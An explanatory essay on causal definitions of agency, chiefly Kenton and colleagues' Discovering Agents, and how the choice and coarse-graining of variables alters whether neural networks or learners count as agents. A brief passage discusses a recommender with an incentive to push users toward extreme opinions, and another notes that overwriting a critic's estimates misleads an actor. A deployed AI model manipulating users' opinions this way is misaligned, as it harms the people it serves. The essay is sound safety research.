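# Choosing Variables When Applying Causal Definitions of Agency to Neural Networks

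## What does a causal definition of agency require?

In philosophy and AI research, an agent is a system that acts in pursuit of a goal. Most people would count humans as agents and rocks as non-agents, but thermostats, firms and trained neural networks are harder to classify, and researchers have proposed many criteria. Under a causal definition, whether a system is an agent depends on how it would behave if its behaviour had different consequences. Because the definition is stated in terms of causal models, experiments can in principle settle whether a given system meets it. But an analyst must first choose variables to describe the system, and analysts who choose different variables can reach different verdicts. The choice is especially hard for a neural network, whose raw description is a very large collection of unlabelled numbers.

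*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives what it calls the first formal causal definition of agents. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy (the rule by which it picks actions) if its actions affected the world differently. Kenton and colleagues were motivated by safety, since a system that competently pursues a goal can do harm in conditions its designers did not foresee. Researchers who analysed such systems with causal diagrams had often assumed which parts were agents.

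The idea behind the definition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom an agent's outputs are moved by reasons. For example, a firm sets its price to maximise profit, and would probably set a different one if its customers became more sensitive to price and it found out. By contrast, a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe cuts the flow of water as well as any purpose-built plug, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The two cases are hard to tell apart by looking only at what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier proposal by Orseau, McGill and Legg, which measures agency by how far an objective helps to compress a description of the system's behaviour.

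### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and from noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill, without noise. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and 0 otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. If the meat is on the grill, how well it cooks depends on the flame. When the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

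An intervention sets a variable or replaces its equation from outside, while the rest of the model runs as before. If someone forces the flame to 1 regardless of the gas level, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays at 3, because changes travel only forward along the arrows. Interventions also define the arrows, which mark direct causes. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first can still change the second while all the other variables are held fixed at some setting. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the model includes. If the gas level is removed from the model, the knob becomes a direct cause of the flame.

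Forcing the flame to 1 is a hard intervention, which replaces an equation with a constant. A soft intervention replaces the equation with a different function. For example, a mechanic could fit a valve that lets through half as much gas at each knob setting.

The variables so far are object-level variables, which describe something that happens in one run, such as a knob position or a flame. The definition of agency also needs mechanism variables, each of which stands for the rule by which an object-level variable depends on its causes. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) gives the example of Mr Jones, who runs his sprinkler because it makes his grass green. Whether the sprinkler is on and how green the grass is are object-level variables. The grass's mechanism is how it responds to water, and the sprinkler's mechanism is Jones's watering policy. If Jones replants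 the lawn with a variety that needs less water, he may well water less, so there is a causal arrow from the grass's mechanism to the sprinkler's. Causal modellers usually assume that there are no arrows between mechanisms. For example, the law that relates temperature to altitude does not change when something else in the model does. Agents violate this assumption, and the definition uses the violation to identify them.

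Kenton and colleagues give each object-level variable exactly one mechanism variable. They forbid loops among the object-level arrows but allow them among the mechanisms, since two players may each adapt to the other's policy. The two levels are easiest to distinguish in a situation that repeats. An intervention on a mechanism stays in place over many episodes, so the system has time to learn about it. An intervention on an object-level variable happens in a single episode after learning has settled, when the system can no longer adapt. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) call interventions on mechanisms pre-policy and those on object-level variables post-policy.

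### The mouse and the cheese

*Discovering Agents* works through the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse moves left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its new position X matches D with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand square. The utility U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

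A mouse that moves right succeeds if it lands on the right and the cheese is there, or if it slips to the left and the cheese is there instead. The probability of success is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. Moving left succeeds with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30. The first expression minus the second is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Right is therefore the better move when p and q are both above 0.5 or both below it, and left is better when one is above and the other below. If either equals 0.5, the move makes no difference.

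| p (move succeeds) | q (cheese on right) | Cheese if it moves right | Cheese if it moves left | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | right |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |

In this model, p is the mechanism of X, q is the mechanism of U, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism of D. When p drops from 0.75 to 0.25 and q stays at 0.9, a mouse that has learned of the change switches from right to left, so there is an arrow from the ice mechanism to the policy. It also switches when q drops from 0.9 to 0.1 and p stays at 0.75, so there is another arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy. A small change may not reveal an arrow. Lowering p only from 0.75 to 0.6 would shrink the advantage of moving right from 0.40 to 0.16 but leave the policy unchanged,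 and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the mouse was indifferent to ice.

### Which arrows are terminal

Both arrows show the mouse adapting, but the mouse cares about the ice only because ice affects its chances of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture this difference with terminal edges. A terminal edge is an influence of one mechanism on another that marks the first mechanism's variable as valued for its own sake and the second's as a decision. An arrow must pass two tests to count as a terminal edge.

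One test of whether a system values a variable is to cut the variable off from everything it affects, in a way the system can learn about, and check whether the policy still responds to the variable's mechanism. U has no effects to cut, so the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy remains. X affects U, because the mouse's position affects whether it gets cheese. A simple way to cut that link is to set q to 0.5, which makes cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. The difference (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is then zero for every p, so the mouse has no reason to react to the ice, and the arrow from the ice mechanism to the policy disappears.

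In the other test, the experimenter cuts the possible decision variable off from everything it affects, and this time the response should vanish. Setting p to 0.5 does this for the mouse. Its move no longer influences where it lands, so the difference is zero for every q and its policy stops tracking the cheese. The test excludes mechanisms that respond for ordinary physical reasons. If a change in a building's heating makes a pipe expand, the pipe still expands after an engineer disconnects everything downstream of it, so its width doesn't count as a decision. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy passes both tests and is the only terminal edge in the model.

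### The two algorithms

Algorithm 1 applies this reasoning to every ordered pair from the full list of object-level and mechanism variables. For each pair, the experimenter fixes all other variables by intervention, varies the first variable, and draws an arrow from it to the second if the second's distribution ever changes. The experimenter then uses the two tests above to identify the terminal edges.

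Before the procedure as written can declare an arrow absent, it has to go through every joint setting of the remaining variables, and the number of settings grows exponentially with the number of variables. Kenton, replying to a question under the forum post that announced the paper (zac_kenton, 2022, *Discovering Agents*), guessed that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. Exponential growth hardly matters in the mouse example, which has six variables, but it would in large systems. For those, Kenton suggested using faster discovery methods, which need extra assumptions, or replacing detailed variables with fewer or less detailed ones (coarse-graining).

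Algorithm 2 labels a variable as a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, as a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one, and as a chance variable otherwise. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the algorithm labels D as a decision, U as a utility and X as a chance variable, which matches the diagram a game theorist would draw by hand.

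Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one decision that influences at least one utility.
- Every agent plays optimally, whatever the experimenter has done to the mechanisms.
- An agent that faces a tie always breaks it the same way. Otherwise a mouse on perfectly random ice might switch moves for no reason and seem to be responding to something.
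- Only decisions have mechanisms that receive terminal edges.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes through any deterministic function, including none at all.

These are strong conditions. The first fails in assistance games, which safety researchers care about. In these games, a robot and a human share one utility, which the robot has to infer from the human's behaviour, and Algorithm 2 merges the two into a single agent. A mouse that learned slowly, or a firm that priced by habit, would violate the second. The fourth nearly assumes what we want to find out, because it rules out anything except a decision having a decision's signature. The theorem is best read as a consistency check, showing that the procedure finds the game if the system really is a game between ideal players. Under much weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions if the model includes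 something the agent steers towards and the experimenter can change the best policy in a way the agent can notice. However, it may also report decisions that are not there.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) restates the definition and tightens it in two places. First, it treats utility as a function of the object-level variables instead of as a separate variable. The paper gives the example of two agents who both care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few. Separate utility variables for these agents would constrain each other logically, and the arrows in a causal model cannot represent a logical constraint. Second, the paper addresses the problem that every variable is an optimal agent for a constant utility, because any behaviour is best when all outcomes are worth the same. It calls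 an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour, given the same inputs, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, a condition that excludes the rock.

### A neural network as a causal model

A neural network fits the definition of a structural causal model. It consists of simple units in layers, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations of earlier units. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) apply the definition to a language model with 7 billion parameters. The input text is the outside conditions, the activations and outputs are the variables, and the network's own computations are the equations. A researcher intervenes by overwriting some activations during a run and letting the later layers compute from the new values. This is a causal model of the network, and McGrath and colleagues caution that it does not imply the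 network has learned a causal model of the world.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a full description of a small network that receives two pairs of shapes and reports whether the pairs are both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. The network has eight input units, twenty-four intermediate units and two outputs, and the equation for each intermediate unit is a weighted sum with negative results set to zero. Such a network is close to ideal for causal study because anyone with access can measure and set its variables exactly, as often as they like. A meteorologist or an economist can do neither with most of the variables in the systems they study. Interpretability researchers now routinely treat networks as causal models. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of the language model Llama, represents both the network and the algorithm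 it may be running as causal models.

The equations don't show what the units represent. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of their network by hand, so they know which four units jointly represent whether the first pair is equal. They report that when they train the same network on the same task, looking at the weights gives no insight into whether it works that way. A decision or a utility would be no easier to identify, because a unit that helped to encode a goal would have the same kind of equation as its neighbours.

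Algorithm 2 also cannot supply the labels if the analyst just uses the network's units as the variables. A unit's mechanism is its weights, and in a trained network that is no longer learning, changing one unit's weights leaves the others' unchanged. There are therefore no arrows between mechanisms, so there are no terminal edges and no agents, as in the three-variable chain that Kenton and colleagues give as an example of a system without agents. (They usually treat the training process as the agent, rather than the frozen policy it produces.) An analyst who suspects that the network weighs outcomes and chooses among actions needs variables for those outcomes and actions, and has to specify which activation patterns they correspond to.

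### Where the variables come from

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not specify how to choose variables. Their algorithms work out a model's structure from a given set. Ryan Carey, another researcher on causal models of incentives, argued in a comment on zac_kenton's post that a physical system does not come divided into object-level and mechanism variables. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a policy, and Carey doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, agreed that the formalism relies on the division but replied that it can be derived from repeated interactions. If a gambler plays the same slot machines round after round, the policy in round two depends on what happened in round one. Dropping the first round's events from the model and merging each mechanism with its counterpart in the other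 round produces the two levels, including the terminal edge. The analyst still needs some other way to identify the object-level variables of the repeated situation.

The paper gives advice on choosing variables, but no method for doing so. Variables should represent things the analyst is concerned with, either because an agent might act through them or because they might matter in themselves. It should be clear how to measure and intervene on each variable and its mechanism. The values of a variable should cover every possibility without overlapping, and no variable's value should rule out another's by logic alone. A network's activations do well on most of these criteria, since a researcher can read and set them at will, but they fail the first because hardly anyone is concerned with an individual unit for its own sake.

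Two further pieces of advice come from mistakes in earlier work. Modellers should state whether each variable is object-level or a mechanism, because a previous paper caused confusion by drawing a policy as though it were an ordinary event. They should also distinguish what an agent values from what is merely useful to it. Kenton and colleagues consider the level of coarse-graining particularly important, but they give no rule for choosing it and warn only that it "may have an impact on whether agents are discovered".

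## How does the verdict change with the choice of variables?

### Leaving variables out

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint (B), a workshop builds a thermometer from it (T), and the thermometer's reading is correct or not (C). An analyst who includes all three variables finds that the designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints differently or if people measured temperature on another scale. The mechanisms of T and C therefore both have arrows to the mechanism of B. Only the arrow from C's mechanism is terminal, because the designer would not care how the workshop read blueprints if the thermometer did not affect whether readings were correct. Algorithm 2 uses terminal edges to label variables, so it labels B a decision and C a utility.

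Another analyst leaves out the blueprint. Changing the temperature scale would still lead to a different thermometer, so this analyst finds an arrow from C's mechanism to T's that the first analyst did not. The two analysts do not contradict each other, because they mean different things by T's mechanism. In the full model it is how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, which the change of scale does not affect, while in the smaller model it is which thermometers get made. A third analyst keeps the blueprint but leaves out whether the reading is correct, and concludes that the designer wants a certain kind of thermometer for its own sake.

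| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | blueprint | correct reading |
| thermometer, correct reading | thermometer | correct reading |
| blueprint, thermometer | blueprint | thermometer |

When a model leaves out a decision or utility variable, the label generally moves to the nearest variable that remains. If the model lacks the true utility but includes some of its direct causes, the algorithm labels those causes as utilities. If it lacks the true decision but includes some of its direct effects, the algorithm labels those effects as decisions. If no suitable variable remains, the algorithm finds no agent. For example, a model of the thermometer alone contains no agent because it has no second mechanism for the thermometer's mechanism to respond to.

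Kenton and colleagues consider all three labellings reasonable in context, since people talk about deciding to make a particular kind of thermometer. But some predictions based on the labels are wrong. In the example of the mouse on the icy floor, an analyst who leaves out the cheese sees the mouse switch its move from right to left when p, the chance that a move succeeds, falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Nothing in this model is downstream of the mouse's position X, so the algorithm labels X as a utility, and the analyst concludes that the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square. This conclusion no longer predicts the mouse's behaviour once someone moves the cheese.

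Leaving out the move causes a smaller error. The mechanism of X becomes the share of runs in which the mouse ends up on the right, which is 0.75 when the cheese is usually on the right and 0.25 when it is usually on the left. The algorithm labels the position as a decision and the cheese as a utility, so it misplaces the choice but still correctly identifies the mouse's goal.

A model can also miss an agent because it leaves out what the agent can do. MacDermott and colleagues return to Mr Jones, who waters his lawn to keep it green. If his sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still be free to walk around his garden. They conclude that agency is relative to the "frame" the variables define.

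### One agent or two?

Coarse-graining can also change the number of agents. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a common design called actor-critic has two parts. The actor takes an action A, which affects the state of the world S, which determines the reward R. The critic gives an estimate Q of the reward for each possible action. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility Y is the critic's estimate for the action taken, so the actor does best by taking the action with the highest estimate. The critic's utility W is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate equals the reward.

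Suppose there are two actions and two states. Action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8, action 0 does so with probability 0.2, and only state 1 brings a reward, which is 1. An accurate critic estimates an expected reward of 0.8 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 0, so the actor takes action 1. If the reward moves to state 0, the estimates swap and the actor takes action 0.

In the detailed model, Algorithm 1 finds no arrow from the reward's mechanism to the actor's policy, because the test holds the critic's policy fixed. With the critic's estimates fixed at 0.8 and 0.2, the actor keeps taking action 1 no matter where the reward is. The critic responds to the reward and the actor responds to the critic, so the algorithms identify two agents, the actor with utility Y and the critic with utility W.

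In a coarser model with only A, S and R, the critic is not held fixed, so moving the reward changes the action and the missing arrow appears. This arrow passes both tests for a terminal edge. It passes one because R has no effects in this model to cut. It passes the other because, if both actions lead to state 1 equally often, the critic's estimates tie, and an actor that breaks ties in favour of action 1 takes that action wherever the reward is. The algorithms report one agent, with A as its decision and R as its utility.

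The two graphs have different implications for safety. A standard criterion for incentives in a single-agent graph is whether a variable lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. In the coarse graph, the path runs from A through S to R, so the system is trying to influence both the state and the reward. In the detailed graph, the actor's path goes straight from A to Y, and the critic's goes from Q through Y to W. Neither path passes through S or R, so someone who applied the criterion to the actor and critic separately would conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the world.

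| Graph | Agents | Is the system trying to influence state and reward? |
|---|---|---|
| critic as the only agent | one | no, which is wrong |
| detailed graph, actor and critic | two | the one-agent criterion does not apply |
| coarse graph, action, state and reward | one | yes, both |

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised the puzzle in 2019 with a graph that represented the critic as the only agent. Kenton and colleagues reply that this graph is wrong, because experiments would show that the actor also makes a decision. Their detailed graph avoids the false answer, but no answer can be derived from it until someone defines incentives for several agents acting jointly.

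Jørgensen and colleagues prove an earlier claim, made without proof, that the coarse graph accurately describes the same system. They use causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a high-level model match corresponding interventions on a low-level one. The critic's best estimate can be written in terms of the mechanisms of the state and the reward. Substituting that expression into the actor's rule gives the single agent's rule. The two models therefore agree on the action (A), state (S) and reward (R) under any intervention on the mechanisms of those variables.

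The coarse model can't represent interventions on the critic, so the match between the two models doesn't extend to them. If an attacker overwrites the critic's estimates so that action 0 looks better, the actor takes action 0 even though action 1 earns more. An analyst with only the coarse graph would see an agent acting against its own utility and couldn't explain why. The coarse graph is therefore better for studying what the system is steering towards, and the detailed graph is better for studying how it might break.

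Cooperating agents don't always merge into one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who each choose 0 or 1 and share a payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and 0 otherwise. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose 1 for both, so the one-agent model wrongly predicts what the stuck pair will do. The one-agent model becomes valid if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt. Algorithm 2 would still count the stuck pair as one agent, because it groups decisions that share a utility. The number of agents therefore depends on the criterion for merging as well as on the variables.

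The same paper simulates a larger case, with 1,000 citizens in five countries that set their pollution levels by voting. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and used a model with five agents, one per country, to predict the new levels. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels. The five-agent model's errors were 95% lower than the baseline's under a voting scheme whose payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and 89% lower when each country adopted its median vote. When a randomly drawn citizen decided for each country, the model did 9% worse than the baseline. In theory, a five-agent model is exact under the honest-reporting scheme, because the citizens' utilities add up to a national utility of the same form, so the remaining error comes from fitting the model. Under the random scheme there are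 still agents in every run, but the country is a poor variable for describing them.

### A mouse that sees the cheese

In the examples so far, every model that keeps an action and something it affects still contains some agent. In the following constructed example, a model with fewer variables contains an agent where a fuller model has none. There is no ice, and a trained network whose weights no longer change replaces the learning mouse. S is the square where the cheese is, with P(S = right) = q. The network sees the cheese and moves to it, so D = S, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese.

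With S in the model, the mechanism of D is the rule P(D | S): go right if the cheese is on the right and left if it is on the left. Changing the cheese's distribution from q = 0.9 to q = 0.1 does not change this rule. Changing the reward does not change it either, so if the experimenter starts rewarding visits to the empty square, the mouse still goes to the cheese and fails every time. No other mechanism has an arrow to the rule, so there is no agent.

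If we leave out S and keep only D and U, the move has no causes in the model, so its mechanism is just P(D = right), which equals q. When moving the cheese lowers q from 0.9 to 0.1, the mouse goes right 10% of the time instead of 90%. U's mechanism changes too, because a mouse forced to go right would now find cheese 10% of the time instead of 90%. An experimenter who counts moving the cheese as an intervention on U's mechanism will draw an arrow from that mechanism to the policy.

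This arrow passes the test of whether the mouse values U, because U has no effects to cut. Whether it passes the other test, in which the response should vanish once the move has no effects, depends on how the experimenter cuts the move off from the reward:

- **Placing the cheese at random.** With q fixed at 0.5, either forced move finds cheese half the time. The experimenter cannot vary q any further without restoring the link, so there is no response to see. The arrow passes and the mouse is an agent.
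- **Feeding the mouse whatever it does.** The visible cheese stays where it is as a decoy, and the experimenter varies only how often the mouse gets fed. The mouse goes on visiting the decoy at the same rate. The arrow passes again.
- **Moving the decoy as well.** The mouse follows the decoy even though its move earns nothing. The response persists, so the arrow fails and there is no agent.

Algorithm 1 rejects a terminal edge if the response persists under any permitted way of cutting the link. The verdict therefore depends on whether moving the decoy counts as an intervention on U's mechanism. One could argue that it doesn't, because the decoy no longer affects whether the mouse gets fed, or that it does, because moving the decoy is physically the same act that produced the arrow.

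Adding the mouse's position X to the model removes the doubt. The experimenter can now make the floor carry the mouse left or right at random, so its move has no effect, while real cheese still feeds it. The frozen mouse still heads for whatever cheese it sees, so the arrow fails the test. A learning mouse that broke ties consistently would stop tracking the cheese, as the definition requires of an agent.

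| Variables in the model | When the cheese moves from q = 0.9 to 0.1 | Verdict on the frozen mouse |
|---|---|---|
| S, D, U | the rule "go to the cheese" stays the same | no agent |
| D, U | P(D = right) falls from 0.9 to 0.1 | agent, unless moving a decoy counts as an intervention on U's mechanism |
| D, X, U | P(D = right) falls from 0.9 to 0.1, even when moves have no effect | no agent |

The two-variable model omits S, which makes S a hidden common cause of the move D and the reward U. The mouse finds cheese every time it goes right on its own, but with probability q when the experimenter forces it to go right. No single rule for how U depends on D can cover both cases. The formal definition of a causal game in Kenton and colleagues excludes this situation by requiring the noise in different variables to be independent, so their theorem doesn't guarantee that the procedure is right to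 report an agent here. Omitting the blueprint from the thermometer model doesn't cause this problem, because the blueprint affects the reading only through the thermometer.

A defender of the definition can therefore say that the analyst was wrong to leave out S. That is fair, but the mistake is easy to make in a neural network, where a single input feeds thousands of units. An analyst who picks a few of them as the candidate decision and outcome will usually leave out something that affects both. According to the forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* (2024), a variable is well chosen if its effect is the same however an experimenter sets its value. The two-variable model of the mouse fails that standard.

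### Where does the policy end?

The frozen mouse also raises the question of which part of a system to call its policy. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat connected to a heater that someone has rebuilt to cool the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on when the room is cold, so by itself it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, they count training as part of the agent in reinforcement learning. They argue that an analysis meant to detect goal-directed behaviour should often include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

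Language models are harder to classify because they can adapt to their context (the text they are currently processing) while their weights stay fixed. Suppose a language model plays the mouse's game for a hundred rounds in one conversation. Its context includes the results of earlier rounds but not where the cheese is in the current one. If the model has been going right and begins to lose, it may switch to the left. If we define the policy as the function from the whole context to a move, the policy never changed and there is no agent. But the policy did change if we define it as how the model plays in the later rounds and leave the earlier rounds out of the description.

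MacDermott and colleagues note that language models can be taught some things in the prompt, and suggest extending the framework with interventions at different timescales. For example, a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve thicker fur over many generations. An analyst could then report that a model adapts within a conversation but not between conversations. This is more informative than a single verdict, but the analyst still has to choose the timescale.

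The debate under the forum post by Kenton and colleagues centred on where the policy ends. Ryan Carey, who had argued that physical systems do not come divided into object-level and mechanism variables, asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. He also asked whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen, and how accurate the ant's beliefs about the battle would have to be. He argued that an action cannot retroactively change the policy that produced it, so only some representation of the action's effects can influence a real policy. Someone has to decide which physical states count as such representations. He concluded that the definition did more to "crystallise how hard it is to identify agents" than to show how to identify them.

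Tom Everitt replied that evolution would have given humans other reflexes in other surroundings. On this view a spinal reflex reflects a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. This reply is consistent, but it makes the concept of agency very broad, since anything that design or selection has shaped will inherit some. Everitt seemed to recognise the need for a narrower category, and proposed calling a system a "proper agent" if it is agentic in itself and does not merely inherit agency from the process that made it. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, and the ant probably would not. He described his thoughts on this as half-developed.

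His more technical answer was the construction from repeated play of slot machines (a bandit problem), which drops the events of round one and merges the mechanisms of the two rounds. The analyst intervenes on a merged mechanism by setting it in both rounds, but observes the merged policy only in round two. The gambler therefore has a chance to learn about a change before the analyst measures the response.

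We can try the construction on a simple gambler who picks machine A or B by tossing a coin, stays with it if it pays, and otherwise switches. If A pays with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, the gambler plays A in round two with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, by either winning on A and staying or losing on B and switching. If the machines swap payouts, the probability falls to 0.2, so the merged policy responds to the payouts. The reward has no effects to cut, so the arrow passes the first test. We cut the choice off from the reward by making both machines pay with the same probability r. The gambler then plays A with probability 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5, whatever r is. The policy no longer responds to the payouts, so Algorithm 2 labels the choice as a decision and the payout as a utility.

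Yet the gambler's rule never changed. An analyst who includes round one in the model, and treats its events as inputs to the choice in round two, finds a fixed rule and no agent. The verdict is also sensitive to how the gambler starts. If the gambler always started with A, the probability of playing A in round two would be r when the machines pay equally, so the choice would still depend on r and the arrow would fail the test. The theorem assumes that players play optimally and break ties consistently, and a rule as crude as this one can pass or fail the test.

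Everitt's construction therefore answers part of Carey's objection. Once someone has specified the rounds and the object-level variables in them, the mechanisms follow without further judgement. But deciding what counts as a round still takes judgement. For the language model, a round could be a single token, one game within a conversation, or a whole conversation. Treating each conversation as a round gives no agent when the weights are fixed and the model has no memory between conversations, because nothing carries over from one round to the next.

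Roman Leventov raised another objection to the division in a comment on Kenton and colleagues' post. He argued that if nobody can intervene on a mechanism, and people know it only through its object-level variable, then the mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination. In his view, only a belief about the mechanism physically exists, stored in the mouse's brain or the modeller's computer. The arrows should then run from events to beliefs, because the mouse learns about the ice by slipping on it. This objection is strong for many social systems but weak for simulations and neural networks, where an experimenter can rewrite the rules of the environment directly.

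Leventov also objected to the assumption that policies stay fixed within an episode. An agent that reflects can change its policy after a single event, and other players who know this can take it into account. A correct model would then need arrows from events to policies. The bandit construction already has such arrows between rounds, since the result of round one changes the policy for round two. It works because the rounds are short enough that no policy changes during one. Choosing such short rounds is easy for slot machines, but much harder for a person, or a language model reasoning at length, that may revise its plan several times before acting.

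Some of Leventov's other examples concern variables that could go on either level. He described the actor-critic system as a single agent whose policy includes both the critic's estimates and the actor's rule. Like the coarse graph, this description has only one agent, but it keeps the critic as part of the action's mechanism. He also discussed a recommendation system from the paper, which shows how much can depend on which level a variable is put on.

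Earlier research proposed a recommender that would have no incentive to push users towards extreme, more predictable opinions. The recommender uses a model M of the user's initial opinion to choose content D, which may change the user's opinion to H. Its utility is the number of clicks predicted from M, not the number the user makes. Since H doesn't lie on the path from the content to the predicted clicks, the proposal seemed safe. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often fit the click predictor to past users' data. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the predictor would differ, and so would the recommender's policy. The way people change their minds therefore influences the choice of content, but a causal model shows this only if it includes mechanism variables.

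Leventov considered M a mechanism, since it describes the user's preferences, and thought the original graph had mixed the two levels. He added that the troubling chain would disappear if the developers calculated clicks by a fixed formula instead of learning the predictor from data. He does agree with Kenton and colleagues that the original graph leaves out information an analyst would need to call the system safe.

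After a reader pointed out that the paper refers to experiments and empirical data throughout, Everitt made a more modest claim. He did not think anyone could yet run "a magical algorithm that lists all the agents in your environment". He thought the definition was valuable mainly because the experiment could be run in principle, which forces people to state their assumptions. On that reading, Carey's criticism is largely compatible with the paper. Two analysts who disagree about an agent can use the definition to look for the source of their disagreement, which will often be the variables.

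### Does the presence of agency survive coarse-graining?

In the same discussion, Zachary Kenton said he expected coarse-graining to preserve whether a model contains any agent at all, though he had no results on this. Coarse-graining can still change the number of agents, as in the actor-critic system, and the labels, as in the thermometer example. The paper itself, however, warns that coarse-graining may affect whether agents are discovered at all.

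If the conjecture held, an analyst could describe a network coarsely, check for an agent, and trust that a finer description would give the same result. But as stated it is too broad, because a sufficiently coarse description can hide any agent. For example, the learning mouse always moves either left or right. If the analyst replaces D with a variable for whether the mouse moved at all, its value is always yes, regardless of any change to the ice or the cheese. Kenton presumably had more sensible descriptions in mind, but the conjecture needs a condition that excludes the others.

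Coarse-graining can also make an agent appear. The frozen mouse that sees the cheese is one example, though a defender can dismiss it because the smaller model has a hidden common cause. The gambler is a more serious counterexample. Dropping round one produces an agent that the detailed model lacks, and it leaves no hidden common cause, since the earlier result affects the gambler's next choice but not the next payout. The smaller model correctly predicts what the gambler chooses and what happens when someone else makes the choice. This is also the coarse-graining that Kenton and colleagues recommend for finding the mechanisms.

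Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that preserves part of the conjecture. They show that a coarse variable is not an agent in their non-trivial sense if the detailed mechanisms behind it never respond to anything and three other conditions hold. The coarse model must be a valid abstraction, each setting of its mechanisms must correspond to some intervention on the detailed model, and it must keep different values of the variable's causes distinct. The proof relies on a fixed rule producing the same behaviour whenever it gets the same inputs, which helps only if the coarse model keeps those inputs. The mouse's model dropped the sight of the cheese and the gambler's dropped the previous round, so in both cases a fixed rule looked like a policy that adapts.

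A narrower version of the conjecture is more plausible. The analyst would first decide what counts as the policy and over what timescale it may adapt, and would then allow only coarse-grainings that keep all of the policy's inputs. That should prevent agents from appearing. To prevent them from disappearing, the coarse model would also have to keep the decision, its separate options, and at least one thing the agent steers towards. These are among the conditions that guarantee that Kenton and colleagues' procedure will find a decision. Nobody has proved the narrower version in full, and Jørgensen and colleagues list a more complete theory of when agency emerges as future work. Even if the narrower version is true, it would be hard to use on an unfamiliar network, because the analyst would have to know the network's decisions, their inputs and their targets before choosing a safe description.

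## Do graded measures of goal-directedness avoid the problem?

A graded measure scores how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or not. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines one called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Unlike Kenton and colleagues' definition, MEG does not require the analyst to sort variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. But the analyst still has to choose a target, meaning the variable or variables that the system might be trying to affect. The same mouse can get the lowest possible score for one target and the highest for another.

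### How MEG works

MEG measures how much better we can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. Suppose a mouse on a floor without ice sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability, and goes to the cheese 80% of the time. Its utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

A mouse that goes to the cheese with probability a has an expected utility of a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Considering this whole range allows a mouse that doesn't always reach the cheese to count as partly goal-directed.

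For each of these values, we find the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. Our mouse achieves 0.6, and the most random way to do that is to go to the cheese 80% of the time on both sides. A mouse that always went to cheese on the right but went to cheese on the left only 60% of the time would also achieve 0.6. But that mouse is more predictable, and using it as a model would assume a bias to the right that wanting cheese doesn't explain.

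We then pick the model policy that best predicts what the mouse does, and compare it with random guessing:

MEG = max over m of E[ln m(D | S) − ln(1/n)]

Here m is a model policy, D is the mouse's move, S is where it sees the cheese, n is the number of possible moves, and E is an average over the mouse's actual behaviour. If a system makes several decisions, we add up their terms.

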